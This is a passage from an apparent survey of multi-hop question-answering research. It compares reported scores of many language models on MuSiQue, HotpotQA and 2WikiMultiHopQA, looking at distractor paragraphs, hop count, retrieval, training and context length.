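Most of the reasoning's value comes from its conclusion. For the 4- and 14-billion-parameter models, exact match stayed within 2 points of the full-text score when Li and colleagues kept only the last line of the reasoning, and fell by 2.9 to 8.5 points when they removed only that line.

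### Nine models on MuSiQue's sub-questions

Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, gave nine models the same prompts on all 2,417 MuSiQue validation questions. In one test, the model got the question, its sub-questions and its 20 paragraphs. It had to answer each sub-question, name the paragraphs it used and state which steps depended on which.

The table gives the average F1 of the sub-answers and the F1 for choosing the right paragraphs. Neither is a score for the final answer, so these figures are not comparable with those in the other tables. DeepSeek V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion at a time.

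| Model | Sub-answers | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.9 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 57.9 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 67.4 | 83.9 |
| GPT-5 | 46.8 | 85.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7 | 88.2 |

In Meta's Llama family, larger models score higher both at choosing the right paragraphs and at answering the questions. In Qwen3, larger models choose the right paragraphs more often but score lower on their answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the abilities a model needs for multi-step questions don't improve together as models get larger.

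Wording is another plausible explanation, because F1 penalises extra words and larger models may write fuller answers. GPT-5's results fit this explanation. Its sub-answer score is 16 points below Llama 3.1 70B's, but it got every part of the task right on 839 questions, compared with 756 for Llama. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 1,195, or 49% of the benchmark.

Thinking mode raised Qwen3-32B's sub-answer score by 16 points and its paragraph score by less than 3. The model found most of the right paragraphs without thinking mode. The gain in sub-answer score may come from better answers, shorter ones, or both.

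### Scores by number of hops

The next table divides the MuSiQue scores by question length. The 2021 system answers sub-questions in order, and the 2026 results come from Liu. The last two rows count only the questions that the model answered before its 20 turns ran out.

| System | Measure | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 step-by-step system | F1 | 57.9 | 47.9 | 28.1 |
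| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ReAct | F1 | 70.2 | 65.6 | 50.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SLEUTH | F1 | 76.8 | 73.6 | 62.2 |
| GLM-5, ReAct | EM | 55.4 | 49.7 | 37.8 |
| GLM-5, SLEUTH | EM | 61.5 | 54.3 | 48.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ReAct, answered only | EM | 56.2 | 54.0 | 51.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SLEUTH, answered only | EM | 67.8 | 66.0 | 58.9 |

Every system scores lower on questions with more hops, but the decline is smaller than it was in 2021. From two hops to four, the 2021 system lost 30 points and Sonnet with SLEUTH lost 15.

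Part of Sonnet's decline comes from the turn limit. With ReAct, it ran out of turns on 2.8% of two-hop questions and 17.8% of four-hop ones. Between two and four hops, its exact match fell by almost 13 points on all questions but by only 5 on those it answered. The smaller figure probably understates the effect of additional hops, since the questions on which it ran out of turns were presumably harder than average. Cutting the limit from 20 turns to 10 lowered Sonnet's exact match on four-hop questions from 42.0 to 34.1 with ReAct and from 53.1 to 42.7 with SLEUTH.

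If we treat F1 as a success rate, Sonnet's two-hop score with SLEUTH corresponds to about 88% per hop, which would give 67 for three hops and 59 for four. The actual scores are 6 and 3 points higher. One reason may be that some errors, such as a badly worded answer or a wrong reference, happen once per question regardless of the number of hops. Shortcuts past some hops could also explain the higher scores.

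Liu and colleagues tested a different skill that also declines with length. They gave models only the question and its 20 paragraphs and asked for a full breakdown into steps. The table shows the percentage of intended intermediate steps that appeared in the breakdown.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.8 | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.1 | 84.2 | 72.1 |
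| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.3 | 96.2 | 91.7 |

The models score similarly on two-hop questions but very differently on four-hop ones, where Llama wrote about one step too few on average and Sonnet wrote slightly too many. The percentages depend on how strictly the software matches a model's steps to the intended ones, but the ranking of the nine models stayed nearly the same when Liu and colleagues changed the matching method.

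### Scores with open retrieval

Open-retrieval scores also depend on how well the system searches. *STEPER* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 with no search, with one keyword search and with repeated searches. In IRCoT, one of the repeated-search methods, the model writes a sentence of reasoning and uses it as the next query. The STEPER method trains the 8-billion-parameter model on step-by-step reasoning written by the larger one.

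The GPT-4o rows with a search method come from *State-Centric Decision Process*. In the paper's method, which has the same name, the model writes down what it expects to find at each step and checks the retrieved text against that expectation. RankZephyr and PRISM are earlier retrieval systems.

| Model | Search method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 baseline | One search | 34.4 | – | – |
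| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38.8 | 35.6 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 51.3 | 51.1 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4o | None | 57.2 | 65.9 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One search | 49.1 | 43.1 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | One search | 56.3 | 57.8 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IRCoT | 53.8 | 49.9 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | IRCoT | 61.3 | 67.1 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | STEPER | 62.8 | 69.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o | RankZephyr | 35.0 | – | 12.8 |
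| GPT-4o | PRISM | 67.0 | – | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o | State-Centric Decision Process | 67.2 | – | 51.9 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama scores higher than the smaller one with every method that Lee and colleagues tested at both sizes. On HotpotQA, its lead falls from 12.5 points without documents to 7.2 with one search, presumably because the search supplies facts that only the larger model remembers. Adding the search barely changes the lead on 2WikiMultiHopQA and slightly increases it on MuSiQue. With STEPER training, the smaller model scores slightly higher on all three benchmarks than the larger model does with IRCoT.

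Scores from different studies are hard to compare. GPT-4o scored 57.2 on HotpotQA without search in Lee and colleagues' test, and 35.0 with search results ranked by RankZephyr. The 22-point gap more likely reflects different prompts, scoring details or question samples than poor search results misleading the model. The systems also searched collections of different sizes.

Search is the main obstacle for the strongest system in the table. *State-Centric Decision Process* attributes about 76% of the system's MuSiQue failures to searches that never found the evidence.

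### Which benchmark is hardest

Every system tested on MuSiQue and at least one of the other two benchmarks scored lowest on MuSiQue, in both settings. The gap has narrowed as models have improved. Qwen3-4B scored 22.7 points lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B 17.4 lower, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with SLEUTH 7.3 lower, though Sonnet read the paragraphs through a search tool. On two-hop questions alone, Sonnet's exact match with SLEUTH was 66.5 on MuSiQue and 66.1 on HotpotQA, so MuSiQue is harder for that system mostly because it includes questions that need more than two hops.

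In the distractor setting, 2WikiMultiHopQA is easier than HotpotQA, although Ho and colleagues designed it to need more reasoning. Longformer scored 9 points higher on it in 2021, and Sonnet scored 4 to 6 points higher in 2026, depending on the method. GLM-5 also had a higher exact match on it. It is easier partly because about half of its questions offer only two possible answers, and partly because its templates and database names leave less doubt about how to word an answer. Sonnet's exact match with SLEUTH was 8 points below its F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 14 points below on HotpotQA, so differences in wording lowered its exact match less on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

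With open retrieval, whether a model scores higher on HotpotQA or 2WikiMultiHopQA depends on the model. Lee and colleagues tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models with four methods: a single search, IRCoT, ReAct, and Self-Ask, which splits a question into smaller ones. The 70-billion-parameter model scored higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA with all four. The 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on HotpotQA with every method except ReAct.

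## Scores with and without the distractor paragraphs

The distractor gap is the difference between a model's scores on the same questions with and without the distractor paragraphs, so factors that affect both scores, such as hard questions and wrong reference answers, largely cancel out.

Pairing also reduces noise, because only the questions whose result changes between the two runs affect the gap. Suppose a model gets *l* questions right only without the distractors and *g* right only with them, out of *n* questions in total:

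gap = (*l* − *g*) ÷ *n*

standard error ≈ √(*l* + *g* − (*l* − *g*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

In an invented example, adding distractor paragraphs to 1,000 questions makes 150 correct answers wrong and 30 wrong answers correct. The score drops by 12 points, with a standard error of 1.3 points. If the two scores came from different samples of 1,000 questions each, the standard error would be about 2.2 points.

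Yang and colleagues ran the comparison on their HotpotQA baseline in 2018, using the development set. They also tried a third input containing only the supporting sentences.

| Input | Exact match | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two gold paragraphs and eight distractors | 44.44 | 58.28 |
| Two gold paragraphs | 48.38 | 63.58 |
| Supporting sentences only | 51.95 | 66.98 |

Removing the eight distractors added 5.3 points of F1, and removing the unneeded sentences from the gold paragraphs added another 3.4. Gold paragraphs therefore contain distracting text too, which a gold-only test leaves in place. The distractors explain only a small part of the model's errors, since its F1 was about 42 points below a perfect score with all ten paragraphs and still about 36 points below without the distractors.

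The distractor paragraphs hurt the model's choice of evidence more than its answers. On a sample of 1,000 questions, joint exact match (EM), which requires both the answer and the evidence to be correct, fell from 41.54 with only the gold paragraphs to 20.06 with all ten paragraphs.

### Small models on MuSiQue

The gap is much larger for prompted language models on MuSiQue. Zhang and colleagues gave their models 18 paragraphs per question, of which two to four were gold. The table shows exact match in percent. The scores in the distractor columns are averages over inputs with the gold paragraphs at the beginning, middle and end, because where they appear also affects the result.

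| Model | 2 hops, gold-only | 2 hops, with distractors | 3 hops, gold-only | 3 hops, with distractors | 4 hops, gold-only | 4 hops, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.5 | 23.3 | 35.5 | 21.4 | 32.8 | 17.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 37.4 | 21.1 | 25.8 | 14.7 | 34.8 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.6 | – | 15.2 | 11.9 | 17.8 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41.6 | 30.5 | 37.7 | 26.3 | 48.2 | 29.5 |
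| Qwen3-8B | 42.5 | – | 34.2 | 24.5 | 42.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 44.7 | – | – | – | – | – |

Llama-3.1-8B lost 17 points on two-hop questions, or 42% of its gold-only score. Across the table, the relative drop ranges from 19% to 51% and doesn't grow steadily with the number of hops. Ministral and Qwen2.5-14B lost a larger share on four-hop questions than on three-hop ones, while Qwen3-8B lost a smaller share.

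Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest gap, about 3 points, probably because it was scored by exact match. It scored below 20% even on gold paragraphs, which suggests that exact match rejected many correct answers and so shrank the gap. Huang and colleagues scored the same model by answer F1 on 1,000 MuSiQue questions and found a gap of 15 points, or 37%. These results therefore can't show whether distractors affect the 14-billion-parameter version more or less than the 7B.

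Some of the loss may also come from models being too cautious, since the prompt told them to mark a question as unanswerable if the documents didn't contain the answer. Exact match doesn't distinguish a model that misses a gold paragraph among 18 and marks the question unanswerable from one that picks a wrong name from a distractor, though the two failures have different remedies.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 600 of the two-hop questions, but did not include a gold-only run. It averaged 34.3% with distractors, and 45.4% when the prompt told it which two documents held the answer. The 11-point difference suggests that a model of this size still scores considerably lower when it has to find the evidence itself.

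### Does thinking mode close the gap?

Zhang and colleagues write that Qwen3-8B in thinking mode did at least as well with distractor paragraphs as with the gold paragraphs alone. They suggest that distractors may lead such a model to check its answer more carefully.

In their appendix, however, they write that on MuSiQue every model, including Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, scored lower with distractors than without, even when the gold paragraphs came first. Their remark that thinking mode benefits from noise follows a sentence on NeoQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about invented news events. They also put the MuSiQue scores with distractors at roughly 10% to 35%. If that range covers thinking mode, its score was at least 9 points below the gold-only 44.7%. The MuSiQue results therefore don't clearly support the claim that thinking removes the distractor gap.

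Li and colleagues found a gap for every model in their main tests, four sizes of Qwen3 and two newer small models. Their design also separates the two stages at which distractors can do harm. The model first writes its reasoning from one set of paragraphs. It then answers from that reasoning and a set of paragraphs that may be different. These are the exact-match scores of Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue:

| Paragraphs while reasoning | Paragraphs while answering | Exact match |
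|---|---|---|
| All | All | 35.0 |
| All | Gold only | 39.5 |
| Gold only | Gold only | 47.0 |

Removing the distractors after the model had finished reasoning recovered 4.5 points, and removing them beforehand recovered 12. Most of the damage therefore happened while the model was reasoning. The 12-point figure is slightly too high because the researchers truncated long inputs, which lowered the score with all paragraphs by up to 2 points.

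OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed this result more strongly. When it reasoned from the gold paragraphs and then answered with only distractors in view, its exact-match score on MuSiQue was about 3 points lower than with gold paragraphs at both stages. On HotpotQA the score fell by 5 to 7 points, depending on how the researchers asked for the answer. Once the reasoning contained the right conclusion, the model hardly needed the gold paragraphs to answer. Results were poor when models reasoned from distractors and then answered with the gold paragraphs in view. At most 23% of the reasoning that the six models wrote from distractors alone contained the right answer.

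Reasoning also raises accuracy more when distractors are present. Li and colleagues tested three models on edited questions, supplying them with reasoning written from the gold paragraphs. On HotpotQA, this reasoning added 4 to 8 points when the input held only gold paragraphs and 11 to 22 when it also held distractors. On MuSiQue, it added 10 to 19 points without distractors and 35 to 46 with them. The researchers kept only questions for which the reasoning stated the right answer, so the results suggest that successful reasoning could protect a model from distractors, but do not show how often a model's reasoning succeeds.

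Thinking length may account for some of the remaining disagreement. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode generated about 1,500 tokens per question in Zhang and colleagues' NeoQA runs, while Li and colleagues capped the Qwen3 models' reasoning at 512 tokens. Neither team varied the length on the same questions, so a higher cap might narrow the gap on MuSiQue.

### Reasoning models with harder distractors

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found far larger losses. They tested seven reasoning models on eleven datasets, including MuSiQue, in four versions: one without distractors, one with a random document, one with a random chat history, and one with a hard distractor. They made the hard distractors by having a language model write text to accompany each question, then filtered out examples in which that text might help. They counted a question as solved if any of several attempts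 was right.

| Model, MuSiQue | Clean | Random document | Random chat | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 47.2 | 8.1 |
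| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 60.4 | 16.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, scored 2 points lower with a random document added and 50 points lower with a hard distractor, even though it needed only one right answer in several attempts. Among the open models, the two with more than 100 billion parameters lost 13 and 21 points with hard distractors, and the three smaller ones lost 52 to 54. The Gemini models didn't follow this pattern, since Pro lost more than the lighter Flash.

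Lee and colleagues also sorted the questions from all their datasets by how similar the distractor was to the question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Distractor length didn't have this effect, and longer distractors went with slightly shorter replies. The researchers conclude that the models mistake similar text for useful information and spend their reasoning on it, which contradicts the idea that distractors prompt useful checking. However, the high-similarity groups presumably contain mostly hard distractors and the low-similarity groups mostly random text, so the groups also differ in the kind of text they contain.

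### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between Zhang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues disappears when only their MuSiQue results are compared. On that benchmark, both teams found that distractors reduce the accuracy of thinking models, but they disagree on the size of the drop.

The kind of distractor is the best-supported explanation for the size of the loss. In Lee and colleagues' table, the loss for Gemini 2.5 Pro is twenty times as large with a hard distractor as with a random document, while the models, questions and scoring stay the same. MuSiQue's distractors probably fall between the two. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) describes them as harder to tell from the evidence than random text. But nobody wrote them with the final question in mind, whereas a language model that sees the question can write a passage about exactly what is being asked.

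A hard distractor might even give a false answer. Lee and colleagues describe their filter as a check that distractors don't help, which wouldn't necessarily remove text that supports a wrong answer. If some hard distractors contain false answers, part of the 50-point loss comes from contradictory evidence rather than from overlooking a gold paragraph among 18. A model that relies on its documents has no sure way to tell which one is wrong.

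Models also differ in how much distractors lower their scores, but these differences depend on the task. DeepSeek-R1 lost 13 points to hard distractors on MuSiQue, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 50. But in Lee and colleagues' tests on *SealQA*, a benchmark for models that search the web, DeepSeek-R1 lost 19 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro less than 2. The *SealQA* paper also found that DeepSeek-R1 was vulnerable to noisy search results, and that more reasoning effort brought no reliable gain for GPT-5 or OpenAI's o-series models. Results on a single dataset are therefore not enough to call any of these models robust.

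We can't tell from Lee and colleagues' table whether thinking itself is a cause, because all seven models in it reason before they answer.

These clean MuSiQue scores of 80 to 87 are the closest available to gold-only results for the strongest models. The leading models of late 2026 seem to have no published scores in the original distractor setting, so their distractor gap is unknown.

### What training changes

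Huang, Madala and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Distractor Documents in Multi-Hop QA with Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning*, trained a model they call RAG-RL from Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions and cite the paragraphs it used. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A reply earned 5 points for an exactly right answer and up to 5 for citing the gold paragraphs, and lost 2 for each wrong citation. A separate reward covered the format, with a penalty for excess text.

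The researchers varied the number of distractors in the training questions. One version of the model trained only on full inputs. Another, which they call min-max, trained on inputs with at most one distractor for the first half of training and on full inputs for the second half. Each version trained on about 5,000 questions per benchmark. The table gives answer F1 on 1,000 validation questions per benchmark.

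| Benchmark | Training | Gold-only | With distractors | Gap in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 67.9 | 60.7 | 7.3 | 11% |
| HotpotQA | Full inputs | 74.3 | 66.0 | 8.2 | 11% |
| HotpotQA | Min-max | 76.2 | 68.9 | 7.3 | 10% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | None | 70.3 | 48.7 | 21.6 | 31% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Full inputs | 71.8 | 68.0 | 3.8 | 5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Min-max | 75.1 | 70.8 | 4.3 | 6% |
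| MuSiQue | None | 41.2 | 25.9 | 15.3 | 37% |
| MuSiQue | Full inputs | 54.6 | 40.9 | 13.7 | 25% |
| MuSiQue | Min-max | 65.1 | 47.2 | 17.9 | 27% |

Training raised every score, but on HotpotQA and MuSiQue it raised the gold-only score about as much as the score with distractors, so the gap between them remained. On MuSiQue, the gap in points was slightly larger after min-max training than before, although the relative drop shrank from 37% to 27%.

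The untrained MuSiQue gap is twice the HotpotQA gap. The share of gold paragraphs in the input is unlikely to be the main reason, because it is similar on both benchmarks. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* reports a median share of 20% on HotpotQA and 15% on MuSiQue in its sample.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, training seems to have nearly removed the gap, but the untrained model's gold-only score of 70.29 is suspect. Huang and colleagues report the same figure for only the questions that the untrained model could already answer, and 6.23 for the rest. The overall score can't equal the score of the better group, so one of the figures must be wrong. If it is the overall score, the gap before training was smaller than 21.6 points. The small gap after training is less surprising, since a trained model can pick out this dataset's gold paragraphs without reading the question.

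The gap narrowed with more training questions. After min-max training, it was 4.8 points with 40,000 HotpotQA questions and 14.7 points (a relative drop of 21%) with 19,900 MuSiQue questions.

Much of the improvement probably comes from how the model words its answers. Huang and colleagues trained another min-max version on MuSiQue with a reward for formatting and none for correct answers. Its F1 with distractors was 41.3, a gain of 15 points, compared with 21 from full min-max training.

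Formatting explains the improvement in citations less well. On MuSiQue with distractors, training raised the F1 for citing the right paragraphs from 25.4 to 64.5. It also cut the gap between citation scores with and without distractors from 33 points to 17, but the corresponding gap in answer scores didn't shrink.

Easy examples were useful in themselves. Min-max training beat training on full inputs in both test conditions, and by more in the gold-only condition (10 points on MuSiQue, compared with 6 with distractors). The order of the examples made little difference. A version trained on gradually more distractors scored 44.7 on MuSiQue with distractors, and one trained on the same examples in shuffled order scored 44.3.

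Lee and colleagues trained three of their open models on questions with distractors and measured them on MuSiQue with hard distractors:

| Model | Untrained | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning | With added reward for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.5 | 16.2 | 22.4 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.1 | 7.1 | 34.3 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 46.5 | 22.9 | 50.3 | 51.9 |

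Supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate given replies, lowered all three scores, while reinforcement learning raised them. Lee and colleagues recommend their own variant of reinforcement learning, which adds a reward for quoting or paraphrasing the useful passage. It had the best average across the eleven datasets, but on MuSiQue with hard distractors, ordinary reinforcement learning was better for two of the three models.

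These gains may not mean a smaller distractor gap, because the table has no clean scores for the trained models. The untrained Qwen3-30B score is more than twice the 22.2 in the earlier table. The two tables name the model slightly differently, so they may refer to different versions.

### Why the gold-only score isn't a ceiling

A system that has to search for its evidence can beat the gold-only score, even though that score may seem to be the best a model could do if it ignored every distractor.

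*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on multi-hop chemistry questions. Each question had one gold paragraph per hop, usually fewer than 800 tokens in total. In the gold-only condition, the model got all these paragraphs at once. In the step-by-step condition, it started with none and could search a collection up to five times, getting ten passages each time. Between searches, it wrote a partial answer and used it to choose the next query.

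All eleven models scored higher with step-by-step search than with only the gold paragraphs, even though the search results included irrelevant passages. The average was 37.2% with no documents, 69.1% with the gold paragraphs, and 80.9% with search. Between the gold-paragraph and search conditions, GPT-5 rose from 71.7% to 80.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 73.9% to 84.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 73.9% to 87.7%.

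Most of the advantage came from reasoning. In the gold-only condition, GPT-4o's replies averaged 10 tokens, which leaves no room for working through the hops. Astaraki and colleagues ran three of the models again with the same gold paragraphs and an instruction to reason step by step:

| Model | Gold-only | Gold-only, told to reason | Step-by-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 78.1 | 82.0 |
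| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 73.3 | 83.2 | 86.1 |

The instruction closed about four fifths of the difference for each model, leaving 3 to 4 points. Astaraki and colleagues attribute the rest to the way searching ties each piece of evidence to a reasoning step. Other explanations are possible. The collection may contain useful passages that the gold set leaves out, and the grader, a language model, accepted step-by-step replies that included a short explanation.

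The average also obscures losses on individual questions. Mistral Large solved 13.8% of the questions only by searching, but its total rose by just 2.7 points because it failed about 11% that it had answered correctly with the gold paragraphs. When Lee and colleagues gave their reasoning models tools such as document search, the models scored higher on clean inputs but lower than the same models without tools when distractors were present.

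The chemistry experiment wasn't designed to measure distractors, and its questions differ from Wikipedia questions, but its lesson about prompts still applies. Zhang and colleagues asked for a short answer, so the gold-only scores of their non-thinking models may be well below what those models could achieve with the same two paragraphs. If so, the gap between these scores and the scores with distractors reflects both the effect of the distractors and the effect of answering too quickly.

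Gold-only scores can also be too high as a measure of multi-hop reasoning, because removing the distractors removes the wrong answers in them. In the MuSiQue question about Lloyd Dane's home county, for example, a model can answer without connecting Dane to Eldon if Miller County is the only county in the input. Adding paragraphs about other counties would remove this shortcut, and the score would fall even if the model had no trouble finding the gold paragraphs.

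## Experiments that change the number and similarity of the distractors

A gold-only test removes every distractor at once, so it can't show whether their number, length or content hurts performance. To find out, researchers keep the questions the same and vary the number of paragraphs, the total length or the source of the distractors.

### MuSiQue with 10 or 20 paragraphs from two sources

Trivedi and colleagues built four versions of MuSiQue, with 10 or 20 paragraphs per input. The distractors came either from all of Wikipedia or from the gold paragraphs of other single-hop questions, as in the published dataset. The table gives the answer F1 of a Longformer model that reads all the paragraphs at once.

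| | Distractors from Wikipedia | Distractors from other questions' gold paragraphs | Cost of changing the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 paragraphs | 57.2 | 54.1 | 3.1 |
| 20 paragraphs | 50.3 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| Cost of 10 more paragraphs | 6.9 | 11.8 | |

The main effect of each change is its average cost across the two settings of the other:

main effect of 10 more paragraphs = (6.9 + 11.8) ÷ 2 ≈ 9.4 points

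main effect of changing the source = (3.1 + 8.0) ÷ 2 ≈ 5.6 points

interaction = 8.0 − 3.1 = 11.8 − 6.9 = 4.9 points

Starting from the easiest version, increasing the number of paragraphs from 10 to 20 lowers the score by 6.9 points, and changing the source of the distractors lowers it by 3.1. Making both changes lowers it by 14.9 points, which is 4.9 more than the sum of the separate drops. The interaction also holds for relative drops, since changing the source lowers the score by 5% with 10 paragraphs and by 16% with 20. With about 2,400 validation questions, the standard error of the interaction is roughly 2 points, not counting any variation between training runs.

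Trivedi and colleagues don't state whether they retrained the models for each version, but one result implies that they did. Their model that wasn't given the question could still distinguish gold paragraphs from Wikipedia distractors, which it could only have learned by training on them.

The performance losses in the table therefore apply to models that have adapted to their distractors through training. Such training can recover much of a loss, as it did for the single-paragraph model of Min and colleagues. A language model that is only prompted may lose more or less.

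Retraining also changes how to interpret the effect of the distractors' source. A search of all Wikipedia should find paragraphs that match the query at least as well as those in a much smaller collection. So distractors from the smaller collection are probably harder because the trained model can no longer recognise them by their style. The two sources might be about equally hard for a prompted model that never learned this cue.

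Trivedi and colleagues conclude that the dataset is harder to solve by shortcuts with 20 paragraphs than with 10. The results for the model that answers from a single paragraph don't fit this conclusion. Its F1 barely changed with Wikipedia distractors (42.5 with 10 paragraphs, 41.7 with 20) and rose from 28.0 to 32.0 with the other distractors.

### More documents at the same length

Going from 10 to 20 paragraphs also roughly doubles the text. To separate the effect of the number of documents from that of length, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, removed distractors and extended the remaining documents with surrounding text from their Wikipedia articles until the input was as long as the original. They cut MuSiQue inputs from 20 documents to 15, 10, 8 and finally only the gold ones, and 2WikiMultiHopQA inputs from 10 to 8, 4 and 2. The gold information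 stayed in about the same place.

The inputs averaged 2,400 tokens for MuSiQue and 1,845 for 2WikiMultiHopQA. For 2WikiMultiHopQA, the researchers kept only the 994 questions with inputs of more than 1,500 tokens. They tested larger and smaller models from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o families. Most scored higher with fewer documents, by 5 to 10% on MuSiQue and 10 to 20% on 2WikiMultiHopQA (apparently points of F1). The smaller models showed the same pattern more weakly.

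Qwen2.5 was the exception. Its scores stayed about the same at every number of documents, as did those of the older Qwen2.

Levy and colleagues also sorted MuSiQue questions by input length for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table gives its answer F1.

| Tokens in the input | Gold documents only, extended | 8 documents | 10 documents | 15 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
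| Under 2,000 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 41 | 40 |
| 2,000–2,500 | 38 | 38 | 35 | 32 | 31 |
| 2,500–3,000 | 37 | 35 | 35 | 30 | 28 |
| Over 3,000 | 30 | 29 | 26 | 28 | 28 |

F1 fell by 5 to 9 points from the fewest documents to the most in the three groups with shorter inputs, and by only 2 points in the group with the longest inputs. Scores were also lower for longer inputs, but each group contains different questions, so the questions with longer inputs may be harder.

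The inputs with the fewest documents also had the fewest hard distractors. The removed distractors were paragraphs that a search had picked for their resemblance to the question. The text that replaced them came from the articles of the remaining documents and was not selected this way. Either the smaller number of documents or the smaller number of hard distractors could therefore explain the higher scores.

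A second test by Levy and colleagues suggests that the kind of distractor text matters. They replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia paragraphs, again at a fixed length. On MuSiQue, the larger models now scored higher as the number of documents grew, which suggests that a large number isn't harmful in itself. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, scores fell sharply. Levy and colleagues suggest that models benefit from related information in that benchmark's retrieved distractors because its gold paragraphs are so short (about two sentences, against ten in MuSiQue). They didn't test this explanation, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that the same models scored higher when retrieved distractors were removed.

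Given only the original gold paragraphs, GPT-4o had an F1 of 35 on MuSiQue and 20 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini had 62 and 65. Levy and colleagues suggest that the larger model overfits. The prompt is a more likely cause, because it includes an instruction to mark a question as unanswerable if the documents don't contain the answer. With this prompt and no documents, GPT-4o scored only 2 on MuSiQue, far below its closed-book score in the tests by Fang and colleagues. It may therefore also have declined questions that it could have answered from the paragraphs.

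Models scored much higher on the short gold-only inputs than on any of the longer ones, including those with no distractor documents. Extra text from the gold articles evidently lowers scores too.

### Longer inputs with nothing to distract

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested the effect of length by itself. Their tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and an invented task of adding up three of 50 listed numbers. None requires combining documents. They put the necessary information first and the question last, separated by filler consisting of essays, blank space, or tokens they blocked the model from attending to.

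The table shows accuracy without filler and the change in points with blocked filler.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | 3,750 tokens | 30,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | 3,750 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 97.0 | −11.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −5.0 | −34.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | −1.7 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −2.1 | −15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | −11.3 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −4.7 | −11.8 |
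| HumanEval | 57.3 | −5.5 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.3 | −7.9 |

The models could still find the information. With essays as filler and an input of 30,000 tokens, Llama could copy out 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems without error, yet its accuracy on them was about 24 points lower than on the short versions.

Larger commercial models lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 0 to 7 points depending on the task, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. Claude's results, which include a 68-point loss on MMLU, are doubtful because the published rows for two different tasks are identical.

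A typical MuSiQue input is shorter than the smallest amount of filler in the table, which lowered the two small models' accuracy by 2 to 11 points. Length could therefore explain part of a small model's distractor gap, and probably little of a large model's. The blocked filler creates a long empty stretch between the information and the question, which is rare in training data. To check whether this stretch caused the drop, Du and colleagues moved the blank space to the front, so that the information sat right beside the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

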